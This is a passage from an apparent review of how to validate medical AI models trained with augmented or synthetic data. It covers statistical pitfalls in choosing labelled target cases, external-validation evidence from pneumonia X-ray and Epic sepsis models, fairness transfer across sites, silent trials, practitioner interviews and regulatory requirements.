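All the calculations for labelled target cases assume that the developer draws them at random from Q, or with known probabilities. It is easier to use patients who already have a confirmed diagnosis, but this can bias the result. In the general practice example, augmentation lowers the error rate for advanced disease and raises it for early disease, and 30% of the patients have advanced disease. If specialists have confirmed mostly advanced cases, so that these make up 80% of the labelled sample, augmentation will appear to lower the error rate by 0.8 points, when it actually raises the rate by 2.2 points across all the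 practice's patients. A larger sample selected in the same way would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the result.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix this, because it uses the labelled sample to measure the labeller's bias. If the labeller is accurate on patients with confirmed diagnoses but is biased towards the augmented model by five points among everyone else, the correction will be close to zero. The estimate will still contain most of the bias, and its narrow confidence interval will make it look reliable.

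*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* deals with this problem for ratings of AI systems, where the people and outputs in a test often differ from those in real use. It uses a language model that imitates raters with specific characteristics to help correct for the difference. Like Ulichney and Coston's estimator, it combines predictions with weights. In large samples, such methods give the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are correct, but they can adjust only for recorded characteristics.

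A random draw from a list of all recent patients requires no such assumptions. But it can still become a convenience sample if, for example, the healthier half of the patients never return for the follow-up that would establish their diagnosis.

### Tuning and testing on the same labels

If a developer uses 300 labelled target cases to choose among 20 amounts of synthetic data, and none has any real effect, the estimated gains will still vary by chance. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points if each resulting model disagrees with the base model on 10% of cases. If the chance errors are independent across models, the best of the 20 will appear to beat the base model by about 3.4 points on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better at the 5% level. Both figures are lower when the models resemble each other, but the best model's gain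 will still tend to be overstated.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within prediction-powered inference. When Mani and colleagues used the same 20 labels to set λ and to calculate 95% confidence intervals, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Byun and colleagues likewise reject choosing the weight given to synthetic data by how well each weight performs on the cases used for the final estimate. They treat that version only as an unrealistic benchmark.

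One remedy is to tune on one part of the sample and test on the rest. With 100 cases for tuning and 200 for testing, the test is unbiased but has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Cross-fitting uses every case for both tuning and testing. The developer chooses a version using one half and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. If the halves select different versions, the average describes the selection procedure rather than a single model. Reusing the same test set for every new release also biases the results gradually, because developers keep releases that score well on it.

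### Whether the labels should go into training instead

Labelled cases from Q are the best training data a developer could have, so training on them may be more useful than testing on them. In a rough calculation where augmentation lowers the error rate by 2 points on average across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer who always augments gains 2 points on average. A developer who first tests on 300 random cases from hospital E, and weighs the result against that average, gains about 2.3 points. The test therefore adds about 0.3 points, and adding the 300 cases to the training data is better on average if it would lower the error rate by more than that.

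The calculation depends on having good reason to expect a benefit. If the average effect across hospitals is zero and the spread is the same, the test is worth about a full point. The calculation also counts only average accuracy, and a hospital may care more about avoiding a harmful model than about a small expected gain. Kulynych and colleagues go further and call a small representative validation set essential before anyone deploys an augmented model.

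Developers can often use target cases for both testing and training. Among 300 target patients, the models disagree on about 30, so comparing the models takes about 30 labels and leaves the other 270 patients for training. If the hospital also needs to know whether the better model is good enough to use, it needs labels for a random sample that includes cases where the models agree. With a 17% error rate, 300 cases give a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The developer can then add the test cases to the training data and retrain with the recipe that did better. That final model will be untested, but the hospital can test it on later patients once doctors have diagnosed them.

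## Evidence from external validation, deployed systems and practitioners

Some hospitals collect labelled target cases only after a model is finished, or after doctors have begun to use it. Most external validation studies test a single finished model at a new site. They are good evidence of how far in-distribution validation can misjudge a model's performance, but weaker evidence of whether a particular addition to the training data helped.

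### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table shows the AUC on held-out patients.

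| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 when tested on X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The main cause was that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could do well on the pooled data by identifying where each X-ray came from. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image.

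The developers of such a model could have found this problem without any data from Indiana by testing it separately within each hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. It scored only 0.733 and 0.805 in those tests.

Adding another institution's X-rays to the training set is a form of external augmentation, so the table also compares a base model with an augmented one. Adding the NIH data to Mount Sinai's changed the AUC by 0.003 on Mount Sinai X-rays and raised it by 0.059 on Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. If it is right, in-distribution validation understated the benefit, as it did when Moroianu and colleagues mixed synthetic X-rays with real ones.

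Zech and colleagues then showed that changing the composition of the training data can raise one score while lowering the other. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
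|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The ranking in Indiana is the reverse of the ranking at the two training hospitals. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the confidence intervals overlap, and chance may explain some of the order. Still, a developer who chose by in-distribution score would have picked the dataset that scored lowest in Indiana. Synthetic data could mislead developers in the same way if a generator produced most of its ill patients in the style of one hospital. It could also prevent this, as the generator in the Wiles study did by redrawing tumours in every hospital's stain.

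### A sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals had adopted

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients it did catch. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) were flagged by the model and had not been treated promptly by doctors.

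University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the tool's lower accuracy more to labels than to patients. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to official definitions and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

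A larger or more varied test set would not have exposed this problem if its labels had come from the same billing codes. Synthetic patients would not have fixed it either, because a generator trained on those records would have copied their labels. The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in external validations from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

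### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a revised model in 2022, with a different algorithm and changes meant to address these criticisms. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the model's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the revised model through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it.

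| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures were a fair guide to performance, and at two of the four health systems they understated it. But they did not show how much the results would vary. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral centres, where cases are more complex and sepsis tends to start later.

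The thresholds differ more than the AUROCs do. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch 60% of cases only if its patients' scores resembled Emory's. In Michigan, catching 60% required a threshold of 14, so a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients within one place, so comparing AUROCs would miss this difference.

The study provides little evidence about hospitals with no labelled records, because all four health systems had adjusted the model on their own past patients before using it. Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without this adjustment. The AUROCs also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour of care before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

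### How often outside tests happen, and what they find

Most models receive less scrutiny than the Epic models did. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies, published up to December 2023, of models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. Researchers had tested only 84 of the models (14.7%) at a hospital that supplied no training data, though the share rose from 7% of studies in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

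Reviews of other fields also find such tests in a minority of studies. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found them in 21 of 169 studies and could not clearly identify any independent test data in 136. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, which covers patients with sepsis in intensive care, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in only three.

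Performance usually falls at the new site. In the intensive-care review, AUROC fell by an average of 0.037. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, while roughly one in 20 gained more than 0.05. Changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. An older review of medical imaging, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction.

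These averages may be too optimistic for a small or unusual hospital. Of the 84 externally validated intensive-care models, 83% used one or both of two well-known American databases, and 43% used no other data. The average loss therefore largely reflects moves between well-documented American intensive-care units. A model that passes one external test may also still perform poorly elsewhere. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* describes a model whose AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.80 in its developers' external test, and then to 0.63 when other researchers tested it in several countries.

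The kind of data also matters. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a study of a brain-scan model whose accuracy was 96.4% on its original data and 98.2% at an Indian hospital. It also lists a study of a speech model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings, which included Italian speakers. Developers could have expected a new language to cause trouble, but they could not have predicted how much performance would fall.

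An augmented model's performance can fall at a new hospital even if augmentation helps there. Suppose that a base model's AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.76 at the new hospital and the augmented model's drops from 0.83 to 0.79. Augmentation still improves AUROC by 0.03, as in-distribution validation indicated. If the augmented model's AUROC drops to 0.74 instead, augmentation has done harm. A review that records only one model's scores at two sites does not show which case applies.

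Deployed systems rarely allow a comparison between models trained with and without added data, because a hospital normally installs only the version that the developer preferred. Wong and colleagues compared two versions on the same patients, and the new one performed better at every site. But the versions differed in their algorithm as well as in how Epic trained them, so the result does not isolate the effect of any added data.

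### Whether fairness carries over

Developers often add synthetic data to help a group that is under-represented in their records and then check whether the gap between groups has closed. Two studies tested whether the result of such a check at one site holds at another.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on American patients to recognise skin conditions and measured how often the right condition was among its top three answers. On held-out American patients, this rate differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so a developer could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it differed by up to 12.86 points.

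The researchers then used a small labelled target dataset to find out what had changed. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions differed in prevalence among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for patients with the same condition. Correcting for age alone would therefore have dealt with only part of the shift.

In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay more than three days, then tested it on heart units in the same hospital. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both types of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and higher accuracy in the heart units. When the researchers adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units, the accuracy gap fell to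 0.8 points there but grew to 11.4 points in the heart units.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* covers a larger set of 3,456 models, which researchers trained on chest X-rays from Boston and tested on five other collections. They measured fairness by the difference between groups in how often a model missed disease. For each of 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic, such as age or race, they checked whether models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere.

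The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness in the other collections ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five of the 16 combinations and weakly positive in three more, so fairness in Boston was a poor or misleading guide in half of them. Overall AUROC, by contrast, correlated highly between Boston and the other collections in every combination. A developer's in-distribution check may therefore be more reliable for average performance than for the gap that the augmentation was supposed to close.

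The study also offers a partial remedy that needs no target data. The researchers compared two rules for choosing among models with acceptable overall performance. One picked the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston, and the other picked the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' age, sex or race. Averaged over 42 settings, the second rule produced smaller fairness gaps on the outside collections.

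### Silent trials and staged release

Before a hospital relies on a model, it can obtain those labels by running a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that nobody treating the patients can see. The hospital could compare a base model with an augmented one as follows.

1. Install both models and run them on every eligible patient as the data arrive.
2. Store the predictions where clinicians cannot see them, and let care continue as usual.
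3. Wait until doctors have established the diagnoses or outcomes.
4. Score both models on the same patients, then choose one or reject both.

Such a trial draws its cases from Q, with the hospital's own equipment, record-keeping and delays. Schrouff and colleagues recommend observing a model this way before it influences care, then retraining it on local data if necessary. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study used a partial version, in which the old model kept calculating scores in the background after the new one began to raise alerts.

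The hospital might next release the model in stages, first showing its predictions in one ward, with a clinician confirming each one, and extending their use only if the error rate stays below a limit fixed in advance. But the first ward may not represent the rest. At Mount Sinai, 41% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 33% from the emergency department, and a network could distinguish the two departments' images without error. A model could therefore succeed in one department by using features that cause errors in the other.

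### What makes these labels slow or unreliable

How long a silent trial takes depends on how common the outcome is. If two models disagree on 10% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs about 306 cases to show that one model catches five percentage points more of them than the other. The Michigan hospital recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, so it would have enough in about four weeks. A hospital with ten cases a month would need two and a half years. Small groups in large hospitals present the same problem. Only 32 of the Michigan cases were Asian patients, and at that rate a separate comparison for them would take more than three years. If doctors assess the outcome a year after treatment, the trial takes a year longer.

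Once clinicians can see a model's predictions, their responses can change the labels used to evaluate it. Suppose clinicians see an augmented model's predictions while a base model runs silently. Each model flags 50 patients whom the other does not, and in both groups ten patients have sepsis or will develop it without treatment. The two models perform equally well on these patients, but may appear to differ when evaluated against the recorded labels.

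| | Flagged only by the augmented model (live) | Flagged only by the base model (silent) |
|---|---|---|
| True cases among 50 patients | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded cases if alerts prompt more testing and treatment | 14 | 6 |
| Recorded cases if alerts lead doctors to prevent the illness | 4 | 10 |

The second row shows a distortion that favours the live model. Doctors investigate everyone it flags and find all ten cases, and four patients with other illnesses also receive the tests and antibiotics that count as sepsis in the records. The silent model sends no alerts, and doctors notice only six of the ten patients it flagged. The third row shows a distortion that favours the silent model. Early treatment prevents six cases, so six correct warnings look like false alarms.

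Wong and colleagues recognised the first risk, since an alert can prompt the laboratory culture and antibiotics that their definition of sepsis required. They found that sepsis was about as common after the switch as before, and they pointed out that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. This is reassuring, but the label could have moved from some patients to others without changing the overall rate, and any such effect would have favoured the new version. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. Another solution is to randomly assign patients to care with one model or the other and compare how they fare, which avoids judging either model by labels that only one of them has influenced.

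A staged release also exposes its first patients to the model's undiscovered errors so that the developer can learn of them. Such errors are most likely in populations for which the developer had few records. *The Case for Local AI Development*, which concerns X-ray software for former miners in southern Africa, warns that marginalised groups typically suffer most when a model is used on a population unlike its training data. A silent trial spares patients the model's mistakes, but staff must still spend time establishing the correct diagnoses, and hospitals that lacked the resources to collect data may not have that time.

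### How practitioners check synthetic data

Developers often work without any of these tests. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 people from 14 American organisations between May and August 2024. Nineteen were practitioners building generative AI, mostly for text, and ten were experts in responsible AI. The practitioners used large generative models to produce training examples and test cases, and to score other models' answers.

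Participants' main reasons for using synthetic data were scarcity, cost and speed. It gave them medical and legal texts that privacy rules would otherwise have kept them from using, and expert-level mathematics problems without paying mathematicians. One participant said that a security specialist could spend 45 minutes producing one example of an attack on a model, while an automated system did it far more cheaply. Some had to test models every week, too often for human reviewers to keep up. Others wanted control over the mix of examples, or an advantage over competitors who had trained on the same web pages.

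That control was often weaker than they had expected. One practitioner wanted prompts reflecting a range of social and cultural identities, but "all the responses were about tacos" because a single example mentioning Mexican food had overridden the other instructions. Many said synthetic data failed to depict smaller populations accurately. Another practitioner found no clear way to confirm that the generated data reflected under-represented groups. Developers also have the fewest real examples of these groups to compare with the synthetic ones.

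Most validation consisted of reading some of the output, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". This can catch output that is nonsensical or ignores instructions, but a reader can easily fail to notice that some kinds of people are missing, and reading doesn't measure how the data affect a model. A few participants went further by asking doctors or other specialists to review samples, or by training a model on a small synthetic dataset to see how its performance changed. One team accepted examples when the generator was confident in its own output, and acknowledged that this was circular. Several participants described pressure to generate data quickly and leave validation for later.

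Some practitioners used the same or similar models to write a test and grade the answers, or to create both training and test data, which can hide a generator's omissions. One expert was wary of any synthetic test data because a good score gives false confidence if the test cases depict minority groups badly.

Interviews with 29 people can't show how common these habits are. The participants were also American, mostly worked on language, and were interviewed in 2024, before newer tools and methods were available. Developers of medical models may be more careful, though the reviews of published models suggest that many of them also test only on their own data.

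### What regulators require

Regulators ask for representative data in general terms. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the system's geographical, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. The Act sets no minimum number of test cases or sites. Under its original timetable, these duties do not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027.

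In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published nonbinding principles that call for datasets that represent the intended patients and for test data independent of the training data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment.

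Rules written specifically for synthetic data have focused on privacy and documentation rather than on whether the data helps a particular population. Kapania and colleagues describe a guide that Singapore proposed in July 2024, which deals mainly with privacy, and a November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asked developers to document how they generated synthetic training data and which models they used. With that record, a hospital could at least look for obvious gaps in the augmentation source.
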